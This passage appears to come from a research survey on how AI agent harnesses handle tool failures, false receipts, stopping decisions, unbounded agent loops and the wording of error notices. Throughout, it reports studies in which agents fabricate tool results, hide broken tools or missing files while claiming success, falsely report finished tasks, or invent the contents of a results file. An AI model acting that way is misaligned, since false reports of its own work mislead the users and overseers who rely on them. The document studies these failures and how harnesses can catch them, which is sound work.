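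Gurram's detection rule found made-up tool results in 0% of runs for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. These rates are lower bounds, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged. All 13 models tested were old by late 2026, and the rates apply only to this harness. For example, Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in this harness, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

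A harness can prevent the fault by halting the model's output after the action line, or by rejecting any final answer that follows an action that has not run. With a built-in format, the loop outlined at the start avoids the problem because it stops only when a reply contains no tool call. The model can still write a premature conclusion next to its call, but it then reads the real result before its next reply.

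A test that scores only the final answer can miss these failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% under a simple rule that compared the wording of its answers with reference texts, but only 5.6% when Gurram checked whether it had called the right tools and reported what they returned. It also appeared to resist faulty tool calls well, because it made hardly any calls that could go wrong.

False reports also occur without such a harness fault. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that, among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, were false successes. An agent that has to signal completion to end its run has few other ways to fail, so this requirement may explain some of the high share.

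In many of these runs, the agent read data from the apps, changed nothing and then reported the task complete. Language models that judged the runs often missed this because they treated long, complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. False successes were more common on easier tasks, where agents stopped after little exploration.

Some agents also report success when they have evidence that the task was impossible. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which agents encountered broken tools and missing files, concealed these obstacles and reported success.

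### When the receipt reports a failure that did not happen

The opposite error is a receipt that shows a failure when the action succeeded. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of false receipt in AppWorld.

They let an agent work until it had made its first successful change to an app's data, such as adding an entry, and then froze the run. From this point they created four versions by combining two choices. The database either contained the change or did not, and the receipt in the agent's record reported either success or failure. A model then continued from each version. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed this share of the tasks, over 1,040 runs in total:

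| | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is in the database | 48.9% | 38.5% |
| Change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |

A receipt that falsely showed success lowered task completion by about 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 25), and one that falsely showed failure lowered it by about 10 (3 to 18). These intervals overlap, so the two effects may be the same size. When the receipt was true, completion differed little between changes that had gone through and changes that had not, because an agent that knows about a failure can repeat the request.

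When the receipt falsely showed success, the agents sent the request again in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the same receipt was true, so they did not rely on the receipt alone. In about half the cases, something later in the task probably led them to redo the missing step.

A false failure can lead to duplicates. In tasks that involved adding a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure, compared with 4% after a true success. The results were inconclusive about whether the receipt affected how often GPT-5.5 repeated the request.

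The 51% is far above the 8% of episodes in Limbo in which frontier models duplicated an action after a misleading server error. One likely reason is that Pakhomov and colleagues' error message stated outright that the operation had not taken effect and no data had changed, which a general server error does not. An agent that believes such a message has good reason to repeat the request. Limbo's instruction to act exactly once probably also reduced duplicates there.

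The success receipt sometimes contained an identifier, such as the number of a sent email, that the failure receipt lacked. This difference, rather than the report of success itself, may account for part of the effect.

Six more models continued from the same frozen runs. The researchers measured how much more a success receipt helped when the change was present than when it was missing. This difference was clearly positive for most of the eight models and reached 62 points for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini was the only model with no clear effect, and it repeated the request in more than half its runs whatever the receipt or the database contained.

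The experiment doesn't show how common false receipts are. In the original runs, all 72 changes that the apps confirmed were in the database, so the researchers had to create every mismatch.

A harness that discovers an agent's mistake can help the agent get later entries right by adding a note that names the mistake and gives the correct value. Pakhomov and colleagues tested such notes on a second benchmark, in which agents fill in a plan such as a week's meals, starting from 319 points at which an agent had saved a wrong value. Agents got 66% of the next few entries right with the note, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length.

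In another version, they edited the record to show the agent saving the correct value, although the plan still contained the wrong one. The share fell from 50% with the unedited record to 44%. In a later round of tests, a note that pointed out the mistake without giving the correct value had no clear effect.

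## Do agents stop when the results show that they should?

An agent can read a result correctly, judge it useless, and then make another call of the same kind. In experiments from 2026, most models did this until a limit ended the run. Some agents also reached their goal but kept working and never reported it. Some programs have no limit to end such runs.

### A search tool that stops working

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents questions that require facts from two articles. For each question, the agent could search a collection of ten paragraphs, look up a keyword, or finish with an answer. It could take at most eight actions, including the final answer. The basic prompt didn't mention this limit or that an unanswered question counts as wrong.

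When the researchers made the tool fail, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection. The agent saw ordinary text with no error message. The tool followed one of six schedules:

- It never failed.
- It failed every time.
- It failed for the first one, two or three results and then worked (three schedules).
- It worked twice and then failed for good.

An agent that gives up at the first useless result misses the answers it would have found after the tool recovered, but one that never gives up wastes all its actions when the tool has failed permanently.

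After each result, the researchers recorded three things:

- *Judgment:* on a copy of the conversation, they asked the model whether the last result was useful. The working agent never saw this question.
- *Belief:* on another copy, they asked how likely a correct answer was if the agent continued, and if it answered immediately.
- *Action:* they noted what the agent did next.

All six agents with usable records correctly judged 97% to 100% of a failing tool's results useless. Four of them recognised 77% to 98% of the relevant paragraphs as useful when they first retrieved them, and Qwen2.5-7B recognised 57%, so most agents were not simply calling everything useless. Search-R1, a model trained to use search engines, also called 89% of the working tool's results useless, so its judgments of the failing tool are not very informative.

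The agents seldom acted on these judgments. The table covers questions on which the tool always failed and the model judged five results in a row useless:

| Model | Questions | Answered after the fifth judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |

The first five models answered at most 7% of these questions and kept searching on the rest until they ran out of actions. But Claude Haiku 4.5 got 114 of the 284 questions right from memory when the harness made it answer after the fifth useless result.

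The models usually kept searching even when their own estimates favoured answering. Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of 595 such points, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. Overestimating the value of continuing may partly explain this for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering immediately.

### Comparing decisions at the same step

An agent that always answers at its sixth action will appear to be responding to a long run of useless results, because such runs get longer as the agent takes more steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions made at the same step after different histories of results.

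Suppose an agent has received four results. In one case, all four were useless, and in another, the second was useful but the last two were useless. An agent that stops because useless results have accumulated should be more likely to stop and answer in the first case.

For each step *t*, let *p*ₐ(*t*) be the share of decisions to answer when every result so far was useless. Let *p*ᵦ(*t*) be the share when the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful. The measure is a weighted average of the differences after three to six results:

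Δ = Σ *w*(*t*) [*p*ₐ(*t*) − *p*ᵦ(*t*)] / Σ *w*(*t*).

The weight *w*(*t*) is *n*ₐ*n*ᵦ/(*n*ₐ + *n*ᵦ), where *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of decisions with each history. Steps where both histories are common therefore count most.

Δ is zero for an agent that stops according to how long it has been running and positive for one that stops because of an unbroken run of useless results. It is negative if agents answer more often when they have found something useful earlier. That can be sensible, so a negative value alone does not prove a mistake. A second analysis separated the two influences. In the three smaller open models, each further useless result lowered the probability of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

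A simulated agent that always stops after five useless results scores 0.38, not 1, because its two histories lead to different actions at only one of the steps compared. The results for the four general-purpose open models were:

| What the researchers added | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
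| Permission and a stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission and a written stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| A running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not tested |
| A stopping rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The pattern also held on 300 new questions, for which the researchers had fixed Δ as their main measure in advance.

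### Why a stated budget moves stopping to the deadline

The budget prompt told agents that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question would count as wrong. It also showed how many actions remained. Tool calls carried no penalty, so an agent lost no points by searching until its last action and then guessing.

When the tool always failed, the three smaller open models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action allowed. When the limit was raised from eight actions to 16, their median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. With the higher limit, Llama 3.1 8B's calls per question rose from 7.0 to 14.4, while its share of correct answers fell from 5.7% to 5.0%.

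Qwen3-32B typically answered before the deadline, at the sixth action with the shorter budget and the seventh with the longer one. But at any given step, it was no more likely to answer when every result so far had been useless than when at least one had been useful.

When each call lost 0.05 points and a correct answer earned one point, the smaller models still stopped at the deadline. The penalty worked much better with Claude Haiku 4.5, which then answered almost every question. Its average success over the six schedules was 66.3%, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule on the same 200 questions. This comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because the researchers had fixed formatting problems that affected the earlier runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 still did not decide when to stop based on the evidence.

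### Why agents only partly follow a written rule

The written rule was that agents should stop searching and answer from their own knowledge after five useless results in a row. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, but their Δ values were only about a quarter of those under enforcement. Claude Haiku 4.5 also partly followed it, answering 56.5% of the questions on which the tool always failed.

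The agents could recognise useless results, and losing count of them does not explain the problem either. When the harness wrote each judgment and the running count into the agent's context, then asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering, Δ remained negative for all three models tested.

The rest of the prompt may have interfered with the written rule, because it also allowed the models to answer from memory. With that permission alone, Qwen3-8B stopped far too early, answering before it saw any real result on 55% of the questions where the tool recovered after three failures. Adding the written rule to this permission raised Δ for three of the four models, by 0.07 to 0.28, but the effect on Qwen3-8B was too small to offset its early answers.

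Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack a step that turns accumulated judgments into an action. The experiments show that the problem lies there, but not why written instructions fail to fix it.

### What happens when the harness enforces the rule

The harness can apply the same rule in ordinary code:

1. After each result, it asks the model on a copy of the conversation whether the result was useful.
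2. "Useless" adds one to a counter, and any other reply resets the counter to zero.
3. When the counter reaches five, the harness removes the search and lookup tools and asks for a final answer.

The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | All six schedules: unaided | Budget stated | Rule enforced | Tool always fails: unaided | Budget stated | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
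| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 32.8 | 23.7 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 0.7 | 20.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 | 58.1 | 57.2 | 2.7 | 33.0 | 26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1 | not tested | 59.8 | 0.0 | not tested | 38.0 |

The enforced rule raised success for every model in the table, but stating the budget alone often worked as well or better. The rule's clearest advantage is saving calls when the limit is high. With a limit of 16 actions and a tool that always failed, Llama 3.1 8B made 5.2 calls under the rule and 14.4 with only a stated budget.

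Some of the gain comes from stopping earlier, regardless of the evidence. The researchers also applied the rule to random "useless" labels, which were about as frequent as the model's own. Random labels raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 19.2% to 22.6%, compared with 23.7% using the model's judgments. For Qwen3-8B, random labels helped little, and most of the gain came from accurate judgments.

The extra questions to the model are often unnecessary. A simple program that searched the agent's reasoning for statements such as "this result does not help" worked about as well as asking them for Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen3 models. Qwen2.5-7B seldom wrote such statements, so the program had few to find.

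The threshold of five suits this test unusually well. No tool in the six schedules recovered after more than three failures, so four failures in a row already meant the tool had failed for good. In a further test, the tool recovered after exactly five failures, the point at which the rule made the agent give up. Success fell from 41.0% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 42.7% to 29.0% for Qwen3-32B. To choose a good threshold, a developer would need to know how long real tools take to recover, just as choosing a good timeout requires knowing the distribution of delays.

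The scoring also counts a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 114 correct answers and 170 wrong ones. When the three smaller open models answered at the same point, they were right 15% to 17% of the time. For a user who needs a reliable answer, a report that the search tool has failed would be better than most of these guesses. The rule allowed only an answer, but a harness can offer a separate way to report failure, as with Sethi and colleagues' status line.

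If another source is available, the harness can force the agent to switch to it and get new evidence, instead of forcing an answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a slower backup search that always worked. Qwen3-32B nearly always switched to the backup without help, but Llama 3.1 8B had switched by the fourth action on only 17% of questions. When the harness disabled the failing tool after five useless results, Llama's success rate rose from 5.0% to 22.3%.

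### Larger models and the partial exception of Claude Sonnet 5

More reasoning did not reliably improve the decision. Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the questions on which the tool always failed when its reasoning mode was on, compared with 11% when it was off. But with reasoning on, it also answered too soon on 47% of the questions where the tool recovered after two failures, before seeing a real result.

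Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose decisions to stop, when unaided, depended partly on the evidence. Most of its individual judgments are missing from the records, so the researchers compared its behavior when a tool failed from the start with its behavior when the tool failed from the third result. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start (95% confidence interval 5 to 18). With the enforced rule, the same difference was 8 to 19 points in the four general-purpose open models.

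Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 often continued too long. The rule stepped in on 65 of the 100 questions on which the tool always failed. On 29 of those 65, the unaided agent had used up all its actions without answering. The effect of enforcement on its success was:

| Schedule | Unaided | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 40% | 51% |
| Fails from the third result | 65% | 69% |
| Recovers after one failure | 70% | 70% |
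| Recovers after two failures | 67% | 69% |
| Recovers after three failures | 66% | 63% |
| Never fails | 71% | 70% |

The 11-point gain with a permanently failing tool is fairly clear, but the average gain over all six schedules was only 2.2 points and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The small losses could easily be due to chance, but with 100 questions per schedule, the experiment is too small to show that the rule is harmless when the tool recovers.

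### Stopping when the answer is complete

An agent should also stop when it has all the information it needs, but it may continue calling tools. In *AgentLoop*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a controller for this case. After a round of tool calls, a model checks whether the draft answer is complete, what information is missing, and whether another call is needed. Ordinary code compares the latest calls and results with the previous ones.

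The controller then continues the run, asks for a final answer from the evidence already collected, or ends the run. It does not end the run just because results repeat. This matters for the deploying agent, whose status lookup may correctly return "still running" many times. The agent may still need to check again because it doesn't yet have the outcome.

Zheng and colleagues report that the controller used up to 88% fewer tokens and 77% fewer tool calls than existing agent systems. These are the largest savings among several comparisons with Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With the Qwen model, the controller was not always the most accurate system. It relies on a model to judge whether the answer is complete, so it can stop too early if that judgment is wrong.

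### Reaching a goal without declaring it

An agent's success score may not distinguish between failing to do a task and failing to recognise that it is finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated these failures in simulated houses. Agents had to complete tasks such as turning on a lamp or finding an object, then end with a report before they ran out of steps. They saw only the view from their own position and were not told whether an action had worked.

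The researchers gave each of 1,000 episodes two scores. World completion, *W*, is 1 if the goal holds in the simulator at the end. Benchmark success, *B*, is 1 only if the goal holds and the agent has reported it correctly. The average of *W* − *B* is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but scored 0 on *B*.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. But Doubao-Seed-1.8 also reported correctly in 37.1% of episodes, compared with 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B. InternVL3.5-38B never submitted a report in 201 of the 399 episodes where it reached the goal. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were more moves around the house.

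Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 falsely claimed success in 650 of the 748 episodes in which it had not reached the goal. In 88% of these false claims, it had made no measurable progress. Its *W* − *B* was nevertheless only 4.1 points. A small gap does not prove that an agent reports reliably, because an agent that seldom reaches its goal has few completed tasks it could fail to report.

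When agents correctly reported that a goal was complete, they did so after an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps, so giving them a few more steps would probably not have produced many more correct reports.

### What execution feedback changed

Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with two signals after each action. One told the agent if an object was too far away to use, and the other if an obstacle had blocked its path. Neither said whether the task was complete. The table gives the original *W* and *B* in percent, followed by the changes in percentage points:

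| Model | Original *W* / *B* | Change in *W* | Change in *B* | Change in false reports | Change in missing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 / 56.4 | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 / 37.1 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7 / 37.8 | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0 / 36.2 | +11.3 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −15.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 / 24.7 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
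| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 / 21.1 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2 / 18.9 | +2.6 | +3.0 | +1.5 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 30.7 / 26.4 | +4.0 | +1.4 | +4.1 | −5.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 / 17.4 | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 29.5 / 21.3 | +3.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −7.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and the two Qwen models just below them gained the most. They were already reporting most of the goals they completed, so completing more goals also raised their benchmark success. Qwen3.6-27B gained more in *B* than in *W*, so it also left fewer completed goals unreported.

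GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had made many false reports, and feedback helped them little overall. With feedback, Claude Sonnet 4 worked longer and made far fewer false reports, but more of its episodes ended with no report.

Before the change, Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and MiMo-Embodied-7B had often failed to report at all. The *W* − *B* gap hardly narrowed for the first two and widened for MiMo-Embodied-7B. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B also gained little, but it doesn't fit this group well because it had missed only 7% of its completed goals before the change.

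Chen and colleagues conclude that better execution helps reporting only when a model's reports already depend on the state of the task. The results fit that explanation, but part of the pattern has a simpler one. The six models with small gains in *B* also gained at most 4.5 points in *W*, so they had few additional completed goals to report. The persistent gap in InternVL3.5-38B is stronger evidence for Chen and colleagues' explanation, because that model completed many goals and still failed to report about half of them.

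### Programs with no effective limit

In both sets of experiments, a fixed limit eventually ended every run. The models failed to stop in time, but the programs could not continue forever. A program without such a limit has a different fault, which may remain hidden as long as the model behaves well:

| | Program has an effective limit | Program has no effective limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model stops in time | The run ends normally | The run ends normally, and the fault stays hidden |
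| Model keeps calling tools | The run wastes calls until the limit | The run continues until something outside the loop stops it |

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a programming fault they call an infinite agentic loop. An agent's program has this fault if it contains a path that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tools or other agents with no effective limit, such as a cap on turns, time or spending.

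An agent's loop can have an exit condition and still have no limit on how long it runs. The program Bisheng, for example, ends its loop when the model stops requesting tools, but nothing ends it if the model keeps requesting them.

Missing output can cause the same problem. In an NVIDIA example of a virtual assistant, when the model returns an empty reply, the program adds "Respond with a real output" to the context and calls the model again. The program doesn't limit the number of attempts, so the loop would continue for as long as the model returned nothing.

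To find such faults without running the programs, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan. It works in five steps:

1. It translates code written with eight agent frameworks into a common list of loops, model calls, tool calls, context updates, exits and limits.
2. It connects these elements in a graph, including connections that a framework creates without an ordinary function call.
3. It looks for cycles, meaning paths on which execution can return to where it started.
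4. It keeps cycles that repeat costly actions or enlarge the context, and checks whether a bound covers the whole cycle.
5. GPT-5.5 removes likely false alarms, and two researchers review the remaining findings.

For the fourth step, searching for a setting such as "maximum turns" is not enough, because the setting may limit only an inner loop. Suppose one agent writes the release announcement and another reviews it. The writer may have a limit of ten turns per attempt, but if the reviewer can send the draft back any number of times, the writer gets another ten turns each time and the total has no limit.

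IAL-Scan found 340 candidate loops in 264 of 6,549 public projects. GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The other six loops had a limit in a place or form that the program had not recognised.

The most common faults were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents without a turn limit (14). The researchers confirmed the faults by reading the code, not by observing endless runs. The 68 cases are therefore programs that could keep running indefinitely given some model or tool outputs, and the researchers did not estimate how often this happens.

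The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share may be higher. The researchers checked alerts from two other AI-based methods and found seven faults that IAL-Scan had missed. They ran those methods only on the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so the number of faults it missed in the other 6,285 is unknown. The GPT-5.5 filter was also somewhat inconsistent, keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed faults in two repeat runs on the same 340 candidates.

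IAL-Scan is designed to exclude cases where an agent makes no progress but the code has no structural fault. It would not flag Claude Haiku 4.5 for searching a broken source until its eighth action, because the eight-action limit is an effective bound. The limit caps resource use, but it does not make the agent use the evidence it has.

The enforced rule of five useless results can also fail to stop an agent. Its counter returns to zero whenever the model gives any reply other than "useless", so a model that misjudged every fifth result would never trigger it. By Hou and colleagues' standard, the rule is not a bound because it still depends on the model's output, so the harness also needs a fixed limit.

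## Does the form of a failure notice change whether the agent retries or stops?

A fixed limit eventually ends a run, but until then the agent has to respond to each failed call. It can repeat the call, change it, or stop and report the problem. How the harness presents an error can affect this choice, even when the error is the same.

Suppose the deploying agent looks up the live version and the service returns "503 Service Unavailable". The harness can leave this error in the tool result. It can also add a user-role message that restates the failed call and the error. If it adds that message, it can also delete the original call and result from the context, leaving only the restatement.

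### Four kinds of error, five ways to present them

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, compared these options. They sorted errors by what the agent should do next:

| Kind of error | Example | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The service is briefly unavailable | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | A required value is empty | Call again with the value corrected |
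| Unrecoverable | Access denied | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the situation |

For each of the first three kinds, they wrote a sentence of guidance. The one for transient errors reads: "This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." They also wrote a note that restates the tool's name, its arguments and the error. Ambiguous errors get neither. The five conditions were:

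| Condition | Failed call and its result | What the harness adds |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | Nothing |
| C1 | Kept | Guidance at the end of the tool result |
| C2 | Removed | Note and guidance at the end of the user's earlier message |
| C3 | Kept | Note and guidance in a new user message |
| C4 | Removed | Note and guidance in a new user message |

Because the guidance states the correct action, the scores show how well models follow it, not how well they diagnose errors.

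### What the models did next

The first study tested six open models on 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools, such as flight or parcel lookup. The researchers later added two more models with 32 billion parameters. All ran with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The table gives the percentage of correct next actions. "Note only" is C2 without the guidance sentence.

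| Model | Transient: C0 | C1 | C2 | Unrecoverable: C0 | Note only | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 98 | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 23 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42 | 78 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 55 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
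| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the error left in the tool result (C0), every model except Llama 3.1 8B usually failed to retry when retrying would have worked. The same seven models always stopped after an unrecoverable error, but this may be partly because they tended to stop after any failure.

Putting the guidance sentence in the tool result raised Qwen3-8B's score on transient errors from 0% to only 8%. C2, which puts the sentence elsewhere, raised the score to 100%, but it also adds the note and removes the failed exchange, so placement may not explain the whole difference. When given the note without guidance, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B often made another call when they should have stopped.

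### Why Llama models kept calling

Llama 3.1 8B almost never stopped after a single unrecoverable error, even under C0. But in a follow-up test, it stopped in 41 of 60 cases when its context contained two failed exchanges, and in 58 of 60 when it contained three. C2 removes the failed exchange, which is the evidence the model responds to. Under C2, the model called the same tool until the turn limit in 55 of 60 episodes.

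Stronger wording didn't make the model stop. It stopped in none of the 60 cases where the researchers added "Do not call any tool again." When they kept the failed exchange and put a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

This led to C3, which Woo and colleagues tested in a second study with new scenarios and 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Without any help (C0), Llama 3.3 70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors. This fell to 2% under C2, which removed the failed exchange, and rose to 100% under C3. Llama 3.1 8B stopped in 98% of cases under C3 but never under C2 or C4, so a new user message was not enough for that model when the failed exchange was removed.

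The averages mostly hide how much the effect depends on the model. C3 scored 3.9 percentage points higher than C2 across the seven smaller models and 5.3 points higher across the six larger ones, but both differences disappear without Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. C4 met the study's criterion for equivalence to C3, although Llama 3.1 8B never stopped under C4. Developers should therefore test the form of a failure notice on the model they plan to use.

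The researchers also inserted errors at 30 points in real sessions of the coding agent Qwen Code. Qwen3.6-27B chose correctly in 57.8% of cases under C3, 45.6% under C2 and about 23% under C0. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the figures were 55.6%, 51.1% and about 21%. Both models clearly did better when the error came with a note (C2 and C3) than with the plain error (C0). C3's advantage over C2 is less certain. It was significant only for Qwen3.6-27B, and it was no longer significant when the researchers rejected replies that mixed the correct call with other calls.

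### From the next step to the whole task

In a third study, C3 ran inside the software that serves the model, which had to detect and classify errors from their wording. The researchers tried it on ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools. The percentages of runs that passed were:

| Models | Transient fault: without notices | With notices | Permanent fault: without notices | With notices |
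|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with 7–8 billion parameters | 2.7 | 28.3 | 48.3 | 51.0 |
| Two with 32–70 billion parameters | 45.0 | 55.0 | 51.0 | 62.0 |

The notices raised the average pass rate across both faults by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. Under a permanent fault, a model passes if it reaches the broken tool and then makes no other calls, so a pass does not mean that it completed the task.

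The software gave the correct guidance for 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. It gave none for 66.3%, and for 3.9% it described a permanent error as temporary. A program that knew the exact kind of every fault did 17 to 19 points better, even though it put its guidance in the tool result, where guidance is usually less effective. Knowing what went wrong seems to have mattered more than where the guidance appeared. A tool's developer can provide this information by returning the kind of error along with the error text.

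On Loud/Quiet, a benchmark of 24 longer tasks, the notices had no measurable effect (−1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones). It scores the final state after many steps, and one better decision may not change that state. The agent also received no guidance for one of the faults, a missing tool, because that fault counts as ambiguous.

In a small test with Qwen Code, a data service refused the agent access to the data it needed. With failure notices, the agent reported the problem after a single request in all 12 runs. Without them, it wrote a results file in 5 of 12 runs and must have invented the contents. The notices don't help with silent failures, because the software adds one only when it detects an error.

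### When seeing a failure makes a repeat more likely

Very small models can respond to a recorded failure in the opposite way from what the harness intends. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each test started from a context *C* and a faulty call *a*, for example one with a misspelled argument name. Gumaan measured how probable the model found that exact call before the attempt, and again after the harness had recorded the call and its error message. The "corrective gain" is

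*G* = log *P*(*a* | *C*) − log *P*(*a* | *C*, *a*, error).

*G* was negative for all six models, which means that the record made a repeat of the faulty call more likely. The record multiplied the probability of each token in that call by about 2.8 on average.

The record contains both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The change in log-probability then splits into two parts:

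- *Effect of the call's text* = log *P*(*a* | *C*, *a*, neutral) − log *P*(*a* | *C*)
- *Effect of the error message* = log *P*(*a* | *C*, *a*, error) − log *P*(*a* | *C*, *a*, neutral)

Their sum is −*G*. For tool calls, the text accounted for 83% of the increase, about 14.5 of 17.4 units of log-probability, and the error message added the rest. In a second test, on repairing short programs, Python's error messages made a repeat slightly less likely, but the text had a far larger effect. Models of this size tend to copy text that is already in their context.

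More informative error messages had no measurable effect on whether the agent repeated a failed call, and neither did an instruction not to repeat it. Quoting the failed call a second time inside the error message made a repeat more likely. Replacing the call with a short description, such as "an argument name was not recognised", removed 76% of the increase in repeats.

With greedy decoding, the models reproduced the faulty call exactly in 19% of cases on average after seeing it fail, compared with 0% before. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the call in 27% to 43% of cases, but Qwen2.5-0.5B did so in only 3%, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B never did. The 0% is partly a result of the design, because Gumaan made the faulty calls by altering correct ones, so a model was unlikely to write them before they appeared in its context.

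### Should failed calls stay in the context?

A model's own mistakes are different, because it has already found them probable. Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks, with at most six steps each:

| What the harness did with a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error | 31% | 42% |
| Kept them and added "do not repeat" | 24% | 58% |
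| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Deleted the call and its error | 80% | 33% |
| Kept them but blocked the exact text from being written again | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failure led to by far the most repetition. It restores the context in which the model made the mistake, and with greedy decoding the same context produces the same call. The 80% is close to the maximum because the first failure in a run cannot be a repeat. Keeping the record therefore led to much less repetition of the model's own mistakes than deleting it, although the record "backfires" on invented ones. Reducing repetition did not increase the number of tasks solved, but 24 tasks with one model are too few to say much about success.

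*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) recommends the opposite, always clearing the context before a retry. This follows from an assumption in its mathematical model, that a failed attempt left in the context raises the error rate of the next one. The supporting data are one company's results on a programming benchmark, where an agent solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three.

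Yang attributes that gap to leftover context, but some tasks may be too hard for the agent. Two other systems fell even further short of the same prediction, by 35 and 37 points, although they started afresh each time. Yang also calculated the model's one free value from the 81.2% that the model was meant to explain, so its close fit is not evidence for the explanation.

Model size explains much of the remaining disagreement. Woo and colleagues calculated Gumaan's measure for their own models and found the opposite effect. On average, the record of a failure made each token of the failed call about 1.6 times less likely, and it made a repeat more likely in only about 12% of cases. Gumaan also found that larger models within a family copied failed calls less. The two studies tested different calls, so their results don't show at what model size the effect reverses.

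Repeating a call less often is not always an improvement. All the calls in Gumaan's study were faulty, so every repeat was a mistake. After a transient error, repeating the call is correct, and the larger models did so too rarely.

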